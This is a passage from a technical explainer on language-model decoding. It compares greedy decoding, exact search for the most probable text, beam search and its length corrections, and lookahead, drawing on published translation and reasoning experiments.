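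Wang and colleagues still describe greedy decoding as widely used and commonly available through companies' APIs. This remains true of open-weight models, which anyone can run with any decoder, but is becoming less true of the leading proprietary models.

Avoiding greedy decoding may not prevent every loop. In *Gemini 3 Flash Preview*, a developer reports that when they sent more than a hundred requests at once, 3–5% ended in endless reasoning. This is a single report, and it doesn't give the temperature.

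### Where greedy decoding does well

On short answers, greedy decoding often does as well as sampling or better. *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (2024) found that greedy decoding scored higher than the average of repeated samples on most of the benchmarks tested. The exception was AlpacaEval, which scores open-ended answers by how often they win a comparison with another model's.

One would expect this if the answer is a single token and the right one usually has the highest probability. Suppose the right answer has probability 0.6 on seven questions out of ten, and probability 0.2 on the other three, where some wrong answer is more probable. Greedy decoding gets 70% right, while a single sample gets 48% right on average. The comparison is a little unfair to sampling, since a user can draw many samples and take the most common answer, whereas running greedy decoding again gives the same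 answer.

The gap between greedy decoding and sampling was smaller in a programming test. In *EVALOOOP* (2025), a model writes a program, summarizes it in words, and writes a new program from the summary, repeating this for up to ten rounds. The score is the number of rounds it completes before a program fails. Across 13 models and five runs, greedy decoding averaged 6.38 rounds and sampling 6.37. Each output was at most 1,024 tokens, which leaves far less room for a repetitive loop than a 30,000-token chain of thought.

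### Whether greedy output maximizes a score

In one sense, greedy output always maximizes a score over whole texts, because we can define a score that is 1 for that output and 0 for every other text. Such a score exists for any procedure with a fixed output, so it explains nothing about greedy decoding, and computing it requires running the procedure first. An informative score would be defined without reference to greedy decoding and would also rank the other texts.

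The two-letter example above shows that greedy output need not have the highest probability or the fewest expected wrong tokens. It also need not have the highest average log-probability per token, since texts of equal length rank the same by average as by total log-probability.

Whole texts can be ordered by the probability of their first tokens, highest first, with ties broken by the second tokens, and so on, as a dictionary orders words by their letters. In this ordering, a higher probability later in a text can't make up for even a slightly lower one earlier. If no two possible next tokens are ever equally probable, greedy output comes first for every model and prompt.

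A discounted sum gives nearly the same result as a single number. Multiply the log-probability of each successive token by another factor of δ, a number between 0 and 1:

score(y) = log P(y₁ | x) + δ log P(y₂ | x, y₁) + δ² log P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) + …

With δ = 1, this score is the log-probability of the text, so the mode scores highest. For small enough δ, greedy output does. Let g be the smallest lead in log-probability that any token in the greedy text has over the runner-up, and let M be the largest negative log-probability of any token in that text. Where another text first differs from the greedy one, it loses at least g times the discount at that token. Later tokens can recover at most δM + δ²M + … = δM/(1 − δ) times the same discount. Greedy output therefore has the highest score whenever δ < g/(g + M). For example, if every greedy token is at least twice as probable as the runner-up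 (1 bit) and has a probability of at least 1/8 (3 bits), any δ below 1/4 is small enough. But a near-tie makes g tiny, so no single δ works for every prompt.

Both scores are informative, but they are odd goals for a text because they depend on the order in which the decoder produces the tokens. Greedy decoding is more natural for guessing an existing text one token at a time, when the guesser sees the right token after each guess. If the model's probabilities are correct, always guessing the most probable token gives the highest expected number of right guesses, which is 1.32 out of 2 in the two-letter example. This justification doesn't apply when the decoder writes a text, because nobody supplies the right token and each guess becomes part of the next prefix.

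Greedy decoding can produce extremely predictable text without searching for it. Almost every token in a repetitive loop has a probability close to 1, but greedy decoding enters the loop only because it picks the most probable next token at each step.

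## What exact search for the likeliest text finds

Finding a model's most probable text, or mode, can take exponential time in the worst case, but the search is often easier on trained models. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, ran an exact search on a neural machine translation (NMT) model and found the mode for every sentence of a standard test set. For more than half of the sentences, the mode was an empty translation.

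### How exact search works

Because adding tokens only lowers a text's probability, a search that has found a complete text with probability 0.001 can discard any partial text below 0.001, along with everything that begins that way. Stahlberg and Byrne's search works like this:

1. Run beam search and use the probability of its output as the bound.
2. Start from an empty output and try each possible next token, beginning with the end token.
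3. If the extended text is less probable than the bound, drop it.
4. If it ends with the end token and beats the bound, keep it as the best text so far and raise the bound to its probability.
5. If it is unfinished and still above the bound, extend it in the same way before returning to the remaining tokens.

When nothing is left to extend, the best text found so far is the mode. The search is depth-first, so it follows one continuation as far as it can before trying the next.

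The bound keeps the work manageable because the search never reaches most of the possible texts. The probabilities of partial texts of the same length add up to at most 1, so at most 1,000 of them can have a probability of 0.001 or higher, however large the vocabulary is. The bound doesn't help in the worst case described earlier, where every next token is equally probable, because every partial text is then more probable than any complete one.

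*Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding* (Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar, 2022) measured how much computation exact search takes on similar translation models. About half the sentences needed no more than 1,000 runs of the network. Some needed around 100,000 or more, but none reached a million.

### Empty translations

Stahlberg and Byrne tested an English-to-German model on 2,169 news sentences. They measured quality with BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by counting how many of its words, and runs of two, three and four words, also appear in a human translation. It lowers the score if the translation is too short. A good translation that uses different words can score badly, so BLEU is mainly useful for comparing methods on the same test set.

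| Decoder | BLEU | Search errors | Empty outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search, width 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

Greedy decoding found the likeliest translation for about a quarter of the sentences, and beam search found it for about two-fifths. Both methods produced reasonable translations only because they often failed to find the likeliest one.

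Suppose the model gives the end token a probability of 1 in 10,000 at the first step. A 30-token translation whose tokens each have probability 0.7 has a total probability of about 0.00002, so the empty text is more than four times as probable. The end token is a very unlikely first token, but no later tokens lower the probability further. Empty modes were most common for long source sentences, including almost all of those with more than 40 tokens. In three other networks, between 25.8% and 47.7% of the modes were empty, and the best translation system had the lowest figure.

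Ruling out empty texts did not solve the problem. When Stahlberg and Byrne required translations to be more than a quarter as long as the source, many came out at only 0.3 to 0.5 times its length. They then fixed the length exactly. A length constraint lowers the bound and makes the search much slower, so they did this on just under half of the test set, where beam search also scored higher than it had overall:

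| Search | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Beam search, width 10 | 37.0 |
| Exact, any length | 27.2 |
| Exact, highest log-probability divided by length | 36.4 |
| Exact, same length as the beam search output | 37.0 |
| Exact, same length as the human translation | 37.9 |

When the length is fixed, the most probable translation is as good as the one from beam search. It is slightly better when the length is set to that of the human translation, which a real translation system would not have. Dividing the log-probability by length also gives translations of about the right length, but Stahlberg and Byrne regard it as a heuristic that does not fix the model's underlying fault.

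### Language models with 7 billion parameters

*MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) ran the same search on three larger, general-purpose models. One was Meta's base model LLaMA 7B. The other two, Alpaca and Guanaco, are versions of it that other developers trained further on examples of instructions and responses. Each model received the same 1,000 instructions.

| Model | Prompts with an empty mode | Average probability of an empty answer |
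|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 70.7% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Alpaca 7B | 16.0% | 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Guanaco 7B | 7.7% | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ |

(The averages are geometric means.) Yoshida (2023), in *Making the Most of your Model*, a doctoral thesis that covers the same experiments, points out that when base LLaMA stops immediately, this may be a correct prediction for web text. Stopping immediately is an error for Alpaca and Guanaco, whose training examples contain full responses.

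For these two models, the empty modes mostly came from open-ended prompts. When Alpaca was asked to recite the Declaration of Independence, which can be done in essentially one way, the mode was the first 151 tokens of the preamble. When it was asked for a brief paragraph on the benefits of attending Arizona State University, which can be written in countless ways, the mode was empty, even though many good answers would be shorter than 151 tokens.

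Some nonempty modes were also bad. LLaMA's modes often repeated the prompt, and Guanaco's were sometimes a phrase from the prompt instead of an answer. When Yoshida blocked empty outputs from LLaMA, 17.2% of the modes were the string "\end{code}", a fragment of LaTeX typesetting code.

No exact search on a newer or larger model appears to have been published. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) uses beam search to approximate the most likely continuations of a fixed length, so even an exact version of its search could not show that the most likely text overall is empty.

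The modes of outcome-trained models are therefore largely unknown. Reinforcement learning should make empty answers less probable if they earn low rewards, and it may concentrate probability on a few good answers. When Yoshida asked GPT-4 for a haiku 20 times in July 2023, 17 of the poems contained the string "whispers". Yoshida suggests that searching for the mode might work well on models whose output varies so little. Nobody seems to have tested this with exact search.

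### Errors in the model

Stahlberg and Byrne blamed the model, which in their view fails to account for whether a translation conveys the source's meaning. The best evidence for an error of this kind comes from Shi, Xiao and Knight (2020), in *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs*. They removed every sentence pair with an empty side from their English–German training data, so an empty translation never occurred in it. With a beam width of 512, which is wide but not exact, about half of the outputs were still empty in both directions. (They tested 200 sentences in each.)

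Label smoothing, which trains the model to give wrong tokens a little probability, was part of the cause. It made correct translations less probable at every step. Shi and colleagues' figures for German to English imply that a 20-word human translation would be about 2.6 times as probable as the empty text without smoothing, but less than half as probable with it. But turning smoothing off reduced the share of empty outputs only from 52.5% to 43%.

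The larger cause was that a model ends every text with the same token, so learning to end some translations after 15 words and others after 20 also makes it slightly more likely to end one before the first word. When Shi and colleagues used a different end token for each length, empty outputs fell to 2.5% for German to English and 2% for English to German. Most empty outputs in these models therefore came from a flaw in how the network generalizes. The translations were still too short, at 74% and 86% of the length of the human ones.

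### An untypical mode

Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, attribute more of the problem to the decoder. They argue that the mode, the model's most likely text, can be rare and unrepresentative even when the model as a whole is good.

Yoshida illustrates this with 100 flips of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The most probable sequence is 100 heads, but its probability is only about 6.5 × 10⁻²³, so in practice nobody will ever see it. Any particular sequence of 60 heads and 40 tails is about 11 million times less probable, but there are roughly 10²⁸ such sequences. In about 97% of runs, the number of heads is between 50 and 70.

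A text is typical if its negative log-probability is close to the entropy of the distribution over whole texts. For the coin, that entropy is about 97 bits. The sequence of 100 heads has a negative log-probability of about 74 bits, so it is too probable to be typical. Ordinary sampling almost always produces a typical text, as *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) explains.

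Eikema and Aziz trained models to translate between English and German, Nepali or Sinhala, and drew 1,000 samples for each sentence. The samples were close to human translations in length and word statistics, whereas beam search outputs differed more from human translations and were usually shorter. The samples included an empty text for only 7.2% to 29.1% of the sentences held out from training, depending on the language pair. For those sentences, an average of 1.2 of the 1,000 samples were empty. Eikema and Aziz did not run exact search, so they could not say how often the likeliest translation was empty.

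Their samples show that a model's likeliest translation can be empty even if the model doesn't usually write too little. The model could still be wrong, since even one empty translation in a thousand is too many if an empty translation can't be correct for that sentence. A single sample was also not a good substitute for beam search, because samples scored worse on average on METEOR, another measure of overlap with human translations.

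Eikema and Aziz therefore recommend minimum Bayes risk decoding, which favors samples that resemble the others, so an empty text does badly. With 30 samples, the method averaged 26.0 on the Nepali and Sinhala test sets, compared with 24.3 for beam search. On the German test sets, however, it averaged 34.4, compared with 37.1 for beam search.

An untypical text can still be good. Yoshida and colleagues describe a collection of 100-word stories in which each word has a one in ten chance of being misspelled. A sampled story has ten misspellings on average, and only about three in 100,000 have none. The mode has none, because the correct spelling of each word is the most probable one. Typicality explains why the mode differs from ordinary samples, but not why it would be worse.

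### Rare noise in the training data

Yoshida and colleagues offer such a reason, and it applies even to a model that has learned its training distribution perfectly. Suppose a prompt has N good answers, all equally probable, and a share ε of the training examples contain one of M bad answers instead, also equally probable. Then:

probability of each good answer = (1 − ε)/N

probability of each bad answer = ε/M

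Each bad answer is more probable than each good one whenever ε is greater than M/(M + N). With 10 bad answers and a short sentence that has 20 correct translations, more than a third of the data would have to be bad. But a scientific paper might have 2¹⁰⁰ possible abstracts, which lowers the threshold to about 7.9 × 10⁻³⁰. If one training example in a trillion were bad, a perfect model's mode would be a bad abstract, though sampling would return one only once in a trillion tries.

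Yoshida and colleagues call such answers low-entropy distractors. Because there are few of them, each can be more probable than any good answer, just as the single "no" in the earlier example was more probable than any of the sixty wordings of "yes".

Real training data contains noise of this kind. In Europarl, a collection of translated proceedings from the European Parliament, Yoshida found that 0.39% of 1.9 million German–English pairs had German text but no English. At that rate, the empty text is more probable than any single translation once a sentence has more than about 256 equally probable translations. Eight two-way choices of wording produce 256 translations.

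Alpaca is a more direct example. Its 52,000 training examples include 28 that contain a placeholder tag meaning "no output". For 46 of the 1,000 prompts, the model's most likely output was that tag.

Yoshida and colleagues also found that longer source sentences were more likely to have an empty mode, even though the translation model gave the empty text a slightly lower probability for longer sentences. Their argument predicts this, because the number of good translations grows exponentially with length, so the probability of the empty text would have to shrink exponentially to stay below that of the likeliest one. But the same would happen if the probability of the empty text came from an error in the model, so this pattern fits both explanations.

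The noise argument does not account for every empty mode. Shi and colleagues still found empty modes after removing empty translations from their data. Yoshida replies that truncated examples remain, such as a German sentence translated only as "And". A model trained on them might reasonably give some probability to a translation that stops even earlier. But he also reports empty modes for 28.7% of prompts in a small GPT-2 model trained to finish short stories, and accepts that these were model error because the story data was clean.

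Noise and model error can therefore both give a few bad texts more probability than any one of the many good texts. Better training can remove the model's errors, but a model that fits noisy data perfectly will reproduce the noise.

### Modes of a fixed length

If the mode were bad simply because any single text is so improbable, the most probable text of a given length should be bad too. Yoshida and colleagues searched for these texts with a Chinese-to-English translation model, whose overall mode was empty for 57.7% of sentences, and with the story model. For a headline about a bombing in Thailand, they found:

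| Required length in tokens | Most probable translation | Log-probability (natural) |
|---|---|---|
| Any | (empty) | −7.91 |
| 4 | Four people died | −9.22 |
| 8 | In Thailand, four people died. | −10.37 |
| 12 | The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people. | −9.60 |

The 12-token translation is good, though it is about a fifth as probable as the empty text. For eight of ten randomly chosen sentences whose likeliest translation was empty, the best 12-token translation was grammatical. All 30 story endings that Yoshida sampled were grammatical and relevant.

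None of these texts fell into the kind of loop that greedy decoding produces. Yoshida's explanation is that a complete text must end, and the end token becomes less probable as the repetition continues. A complete text containing such a loop is therefore not highly probable.

These searches stopped at 12 tokens because longer ones cost too much, so they leave open what the best 500-token answer would look like. Fixing the length would not be enough for LLaMA anyway, given its other bad modes. For that model, Yoshida and colleagues looked for the most probable text among good answers only. By Bayes' rule, apart from a constant,

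log P(text | good) = log P(text) + log P(good | text)

They trained a classifier to estimate the last term from a partial answer and added its estimate to the beam search score. Human raters preferred the resulting answers 55% of the time and those from ordinary beam search 30.5% of the time; the rest were ties. The classifier learned from a reward model's ratings, so it may have favoured better answers in general as well as avoiding empty or repetitive ones.

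### Tasks with one right answer

The problem almost disappears when a prompt has only one correct output. *Searching for Search Errors in Neural Morphological Inflection* (Forster, Meister and Cotterell, 2021) studied models that produce a requested form of a word, such as the genitive plural *Brüder* from the German *Bruder*. It tested them on 90 languages, using an exact search that always extends the most probable partial word first. With Transformers, the most probable output was never empty. Greedy decoding found that output more than 99% of the time and got 90.34% of words right, compared with 90.37% for exact search.

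This counts against the idea that neural networks are inherently unsuited to modelling text. But inflected words are short as well as unambiguous, so a bias toward short outputs would do little harm. A second model, based on a hidden Markov model, did have empty modes when training data was scarce. For Zarma, a West African language with only 56 training examples, 81.25% of the model's modes were empty. Forster and colleagues concluded that either ambiguity or too little data could explain the failures in translation, and that they could not tell which from their results.

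Grammar correction is a better test of ambiguity, since its outputs are whole sentences. There are usually only a few ways to correct a sentence, but many ways to translate one. Stahlberg and colleagues used the same network design for both tasks. The correction model gave its most probable output 40% of the total probability on average, and beam search found that output for every sentence once the width exceeded 10. In translation, beam search missed it for more than 20% of sentences even with a width of 500. Wider beams also made translations worse but left corrections about as good.

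## Beam search

Beam search is a compromise between greedy decoding and exact search. It can keep a text with an improbable first token as a candidate for a while, but it never examines most of the possible texts.

### The procedure

The number of partial texts that the decoder keeps is the beam width, k. The procedure is:

1. Start with a single empty text, with a log-probability of 0.
2. Run the network on each unfinished text in the beam and form all of its one-token extensions. The score of an extension is the old text's score plus the log-probability of the new token.
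3. Pool the extensions with any finished texts already in the beam, and keep the k with the highest scores.
4. Stop if every text in the beam has ended or the texts have reached a maximum length. Otherwise go back to step 2.
5. Return the finished text with the highest score.

With a width of 5 and a vocabulary of 50,000, step 3 picks five texts out of 250,000, but scoring them all takes only five runs of the network, which can be done in parallel. With a width of 1, the procedure is greedy decoding.

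In the two-letter example, a beam of width 2 works like this:

| Step | Candidates | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | b (0.60), a (0.40) | b, a |
| 2 | ab (0.40), ba (0.32), bb (0.28), aa (0) | ab, ba |

The decoder returns "ab", the mode, which greedy decoding missed.

Standard beam search extends all the texts it has kept at one length before moving on to the next. *Best-First Beam Search* (Meister, Vieira and Cotterell, 2020) instead always extends the highest-scoring text, whatever its length, and stops when that text is finished. Extending a text can never raise its log-probability, so the output is provably the same as that of standard beam search. On a German–English test set, this method reduced the average number of network runs per sentence from 115 to 93 at width 5, and from 9,770 to 1,168 at width 500.

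### What pruning rules out

A narrow beam can miss a more probable text. In the earlier example, token A had probability 0.6 and token B had 0.01, but B began the more probable text. If a third token, C, has probability 0.3, a beam of width 2 keeps A and C and drops B, so it never scores any text that begins with B.

Even without C, the decoder might drop B before B overtakes A at the seventh later token. Until then, B stays in the beam only if no more than one other text is more probable at each step. If the second most likely token after A has a probability above about 0.016, two extensions of A are more probable than the best extension of B at the next step, and the decoder drops B.

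An improbable opening therefore survives only while fewer than k candidates score higher. The probabilities of the candidates at any step add up to at most 1, so fewer than k of them can have a probability above 1/k. This means beam search always finds the mode if the mode's probability is at least 1/k. For B's best text, a width of 167 is enough. For a 30-token translation whose tokens each have probability 0.7, a width of about 44,000 is needed to guarantee this, while translation systems typically use 5 or 10.

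Beam search doesn't look ahead a fixed number of steps. It settles on a first token once all the texts in the beam share it, which may happen after two steps or after fifty. Like exact search, it can pick an improbable token because predictable text follows, but only if a text starting with that token stays in the beam long enough for the predictable part to make up for the token's low probability.

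### Length normalization

Ranking texts by total log-probability favours short ones. The usual correction is length normalization, which divides the log-probability by the number of tokens. The objective is then the text with the lowest perplexity rather than the most probable text, which can favour long, predictable texts.

Here are three possible outputs. The first is empty: its only token is the end token, which has probability 1 in 10,000 at the first step. The second is an ordinary answer of 30 tokens, each with probability 0.7. The third starts with ten tokens of probability 1/4 each, then repeats itself for 489 tokens of probability 0.99 each, and ends with a token of probability 1 in 10,000.

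| Output | Tokens | Log-probability (bits) | Log-probability per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 1 | −13.3 | −13.3 |
| Ordinary answer | 30 | −15.4 | −0.51 |
| Repetitive loop | 500 | −40.4 | −0.08 |

The empty text gets the highest plain score and the loop gets the highest normalized score, so the ordinary answer comes first under neither. Normalization spreads the penalty for a bad opening and an improbable ending over the whole text, so enough predictable tokens can make up for both. This seems to matter less in translation, where exact search with the normalized score gave outputs of about the right length, as described earlier.

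In conversation, the same preference can produce bland replies. Wang, Liu and Liu (2020), in *Investigating Label Bias in Beam Search for Open-ended Text Generation*, trained a chat model and decoded it with length-normalized beam search. After one speaker mentioned a turtle and the other two cats, the model replied, "What do you do for a living?" They attribute this to label bias. If n next tokens are equally plausible, each can have a probability of at most 1/n, so text that could continue in only a few ways tends to score higher.

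They tested this by having the model score each human reply against 50 stock sentences chosen without regard to the conversation. The human reply ranked 44.7th on average, far worse than if the order had been random. Training that also scored whole replies improved the average rank to 35.1, still worse than random.

Another correction adds a fixed reward r to the score for each token, so with natural logarithms, a token raises the score whenever its probability is above e⁻ʳ. Yang, Huang and Ma (2018) tested this on Chinese-to-English translation in *Breaking the Beam Search Curse*, stopping the reward once a text reached a predicted length. They used r = 1.4, so any token with a probability above about 0.25 raised the score until the text reached that length. At beam widths of around 40, the BLEU score was 36.1, compared with 34.3 for length normalization, and the translations were 97% as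 long as the human ones, compared with 88%.

Both corrections also affect when the search can stop. With the plain score, the decoder can stop as soon as the best text in the beam is finished, because no other text can overtake it. A normalized score can rise as a text grows, so stopping then may miss a better text. When Yang and colleagues let the search run until no unfinished text could end with a higher score, length normalization improved by about 0.9 BLEU.

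### Why a wider beam can give worse text

Widening the beam a little usually helps. In *Massive Exploration of Neural Machine Translation Architectures* (2017), going from greedy decoding to a beam width of 3 raised BLEU from 20.66 to 21.55. In older statistical translation systems, still wider beams generally did better, or at least no worse.

In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, Koehn and Knowles (2017) tested neural systems on eight language pairs. In almost all cases, translation quality fell once the beam passed a certain width, which ranged from 4 for Czech–English to about 30 for English–Romanian. Length normalization moved the best width to between 30 and 50 in most cases, but quality still fell beyond it. They attributed the decline mainly to shorter translations.

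Yang and colleagues explain the shortening in two steps. A wider beam includes more candidates, so the end token appears among them earlier. The plain score then favours the shorter of the finished texts. They also note that statistical systems could not end a translation early, because they stopped only when they had translated the whole input.

The end token is an extreme case of token B. A beam of width 5 drops it at the first step if five other tokens are more probable. A beam of width 500 may keep it, and the empty text then keeps its probability of 1 in 10,000 while the unfinished translations become less probable with every token. Better search gives worse text here because the model's most probable text is bad, and a narrow beam drops it before the other texts become less probable than it is.

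*Best-First Beam Search* reports that BLEU on one French–English test set fell from 33.0 at width 10 to 9.9 at width 100 and 1.2 at width 500. On news summaries, ROUGE-L, another measure of overlap with human text, fell only from 31.5 at width 5 to 29.1 at width 100.

Wide beams don't cause this harm when the user wants to know the probability itself. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* uses beam search to estimate how likely a model is to reproduce a memorized passage. For Llama 2 models and *Winnie the Pooh*, the average estimated risk was about the same at widths 20, 30 and 40.

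### Evenly spread information

If a narrow beam writes better than exact search, it may be maximizing something other than probability. In *If Beam Search is the Answer, What was the Question?* (2020), Meister, Vieira and Cotterell work out what that could be. They add a penalty R to the usual objective:

output = the text y with the largest log P(y | x) − λR(y)

The number λ sets the weight of the penalty. For greedy decoding, they use this one, where a token's surprisal is its negative log-probability:

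R(y) = Σ (surprisal of yₜ − lowest surprisal of any token at step t)², summed over the steps t

The penalty is zero if every token is the most probable one at its step. Greedy decoding provably solves the penalized problem exactly in the limit as λ goes to infinity. For beam search, the penalty applies to a set of k texts. At each step, it compares the set's total surprisal with the lowest total that any k of the candidates could have. Beam search finds the best set in the same limit.

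Even a small λ can change the result. In the example with A and B, B's best text is ahead by a little over 3 bits. But B's surprisal is 5.9 bits higher than A's, and squaring that gives about 35, so A's text scores higher once λ is above about 0.1.

Anyone can compute this penalty for any set of texts without running beam search, so it is more informative than a score defined by the output itself. However, it ranks sets of k texts, not single texts, and as λ goes to infinity, the log-probability of the whole text matters only for breaking ties. The theorem shows that beam search exactly optimizes a rather unusual objective, but this alone doesn't explain why the resulting text is good.

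Meister and colleagues base their explanation on a hypothesis from psycholinguistics, uniform information density, that speakers prefer to spread information evenly over a sentence. In "How big is the family that you cook for?", the word "that" is optional, but it signals the start of a relative clause, which makes the next word less surprising. Beam search tends to drop texts with very surprising tokens, so Meister and colleagues argue that it favours this evenness.

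They tested the idea on German–English and English–French translation models. When they ran exact search with the greedy penalty, increasing λ brought BLEU close to that of the best beam search, and translations with more even surprisal scored higher. But increasing λ also removes empty and truncated translations, and removing those would improve BLEU even if evenness didn't matter, so the correlation is weaker evidence than it looks.

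They also ran beam search with several penalties for uneven or high surprisal. On 1,000 English–French sentences, the BLEU scores were:

| Score used by the beam | Width 5 | Width 10 | Width 100 | Width 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 36.42 | 36.30 | 32.83 | 14.66 |
| Log-probability divided by length | 36.02 | 35.94 | 35.80 | 35.11 |
| Log-probability with combined penalties | 36.69 | 36.65 | 36.48 | 36.35 |

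The penalties almost eliminated the harm from wide beams. But the two that measure evenness most directly, the variance of the surprisals and the difference between neighbouring ones, did worst. The greedy penalty and the sum of squared surprisals, which also penalize high surprisal itself, did better. Avoiding very surprising tokens may therefore be more important than spreading information evenly.

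Evenness is also a poor guide to good reasoning. In *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning*, Gwak, Son and Kim (2025) sampled five answers to each question from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and measured the average next-token entropy in each paragraph. In correct answers to contest mathematics problems, entropy changed smoothly from one paragraph to the next but fell substantially over the whole answer.

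A 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output had an average accuracy of 40% on the AIME 2025 contest. Choosing the answer with the most even entropy overall reduced accuracy to 33%, while choosing the least even one raised it to 52%. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 67%, 66% and 70%. These differences are small for a 30-question contest, but they don't support the idea that a decoder should favor even entropy in long answers.

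### Searching over reasoning steps

Recent work often applies beam search to whole reasoning steps, each about a paragraph long, instead of single tokens. This makes it easy to replace the model's probability with another score. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (Dalal, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) compared two scores on 5,975 questions in ten subjects, including mathematics, medicine and logic.

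At width k, their decoder sampled k possible next steps for each of the k partial answers and kept the best k of the resulting k² candidates. In one version, the score was the perplexity of everything up to that point, so this was a form of length-normalized beam search. In the other, the score came from a process reward model, a separate network trained to judge whether a reasoning step is correct. The percentages of correct answers were:

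| Model | Perplexity, width 1 | Perplexity, width 4 | Trained scorer, width 1 | Trained scorer, width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.3 | 71.4 | 71.7 | 75.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.7 | 54.3 | 59.2 | 65.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 42.4 | 38.5 | 42.3 | 51.2 |

Perplexity gave no gain at any width. The declines of 5.4 and 3.9 points may be partly noise, since the standard errors at width 4 were 3.4 and 2.7 points. The trained scorer improved all three models by 3.4 to 8.9 points, but it also added information from a second network, so the search alone does not account for the gains.

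Dalal and colleagues explain the difference with a simple model of selection. Suppose one of n candidates is right and the rest are wrong. The right one is better by Δ, but every score contains random noise with standard deviation σ. As the number of wrong candidates grows, so does the chance that one of them gets a very lucky score. The expected highest score among them rises by roughly σ√(2 ln(n − 1)), and it overtakes the right candidate's expected score when n exceeds

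n̂ = 1 + e^(Δ²/2σ²)

Width k produces k² candidates, so the largest useful width is the square root of n̂, rounded down. If the quality gap equals the noise, that width is 1, which means no search. It rises to 2 if the gap is twice the noise and to 9 if it is three times the noise, so a somewhat better scorer can make much wider beams useful.

The bound is conservative, because several candidates may be right and the beam keeps more than one. It is also untested, because Dalal and colleagues did not measure Δ or σ and inferred the useful widths from the same results that the formula is meant to explain.

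Noise of this kind also can't explain why accuracy would fall below that of a single sample. If every score has the same amount of noise and right steps score higher on average, the highest-scoring candidate is at least as likely to be right as one picked at random. Search can reduce accuracy below that level only if the score systematically favours wrong steps. Perplexity might do so if wrong steps are written in more predictable language than right ones.

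In the biology questions, many of the choices were close to arbitrary. The two best scores differed by less than 0.1 in 44.3% of Mistral's 2,770 selections by perplexity. In one case, the decoder rejected a path to the right answer because it scored 0.009 less than a path to a wrong one. Dalal and colleagues suggest checking these gaps, and comparing widths 1 and 2 on a small set of questions, before using a wider beam. They tested widths only up to 4, at which one run on one subject took about a week on a single A100 graphics processor.

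### Wider beams on larger models

Larger models do not seem to benefit from wider beams either. Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, tested open-weight models, including DeepSeek-R1, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-235B, on AIME problems and graduate-level science questions. Accuracy stayed flat or fell as the beam widened. For DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, it dropped sharply beyond a width of 2.

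The paper describes a beam as holding "high probability partial hypotheses" and mentions no separate scorer, so the score was presumably the model's own probability. It does not say whether this score was normalized for length. The results are therefore evidence against wide beams scored by probability, and they don't conflict with the gains Dalal and colleagues got from a trained scorer.

Sampling eight answers per question and taking the most common one is simpler than beam search. With the same models, it was more accurate than a beam of width 8 in 24 of 28 comparisons and tied in two. Qwen3-235B got 83.3% on AIME 2024 by voting and 33.3% with beam search. The two methods usually used a similar total number of tokens. Voting adds up the probability of all the ways to reach an answer, so it avoids the problem in the earlier example, where a single wording of "no" beat sixty wordings of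 "yes".

### A guarantee for beams scored by probability

A theoretical result from September 2026 is more favourable to beam search. *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studies a decoder that scores partial texts by log-probability and uses a separate reward model only to choose among finished texts. The decoder can't access the language model's probabilities directly, so it estimates them by sampling N next tokens after each prefix.

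They first show that ordinary beam search can fail in this setting. With too few samples, an improbable token that gets sampled looks more probable than it is, and enough such tokens can push the right text out of the beam. To prevent this, they discard tokens whose estimated probability is below a threshold. They prove that the chance of losing the best answer then falls exponentially as N grows, and that the number of samples needed grows only polynomially with the length of the answer.

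Beam search can have an enormous advantage over sampling complete answers. If the right token has probability 0.8 at each of 100 steps, a complete sample is entirely right about once in five billion tries, while beam search only has to find the right token one step at a time.

The guarantee depends on a strong assumption, which the paper calls prefix competitiveness. At every length t, the first t tokens of the best answer must be more probable than any other sequence of t tokens, by a margin of at least κ per token in average log-probability. The assumption fails if the best answer begins with token B, since A is more probable at the first step.

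The assumption implies that greedy decoding with exact probabilities would find the best answer. When the right prefix is compared with one that differs only in its last token, the probabilities of the earlier tokens cancel out, so the right token must be at least e^(κt) times as probable as any alternative. If κ is 0.05, this ratio must be at least about 148 at the hundredth token. A smaller κ makes the condition easier to meet but increases the number of samples the theorem requires, which is already at least 38,400 per prefix for κ = 0.05.

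The guarantee thus covers the difficulty of estimating probabilities from samples, but not the case where the best answer starts with tokens that the model considers unlikely. He and colleagues show that some assumption of this kind is necessary. Without one, a beam of width 1 loses the best answer at least three-quarters of the time for some models, however many samples it draws. Their main experiments used a simulated language model, in which the filtered beam did best on hard problems and long answers. The results with perplexity suggest that real models often do not satisfy the assumption.

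## Lookahead and tree search

Beam search scores a partial text only by the tokens it already contains, so it can drop an improbable opening such as token B in the earlier example. Lookahead tries possible continuations and includes them in the score.

### One step of lookahead

With a lookahead depth of d, the score of a partial text y is its own log-probability plus the best log-probability that the next d tokens can reach:

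score(y) = log P(y | x) + max log P(z | x, y), with the maximum over strings z of d tokens

*On the Depth between Beam Search and Exhaustive Search for Text Generation* (Jinnai, Morimura and Honda, 2023) uses this score to rank the texts in a beam. The method is ordinary beam search when d = 0, and it finds the mode when d covers the whole remaining text. With a beam width of 1, it is the decoder with horizon h = d + 1 described earlier.

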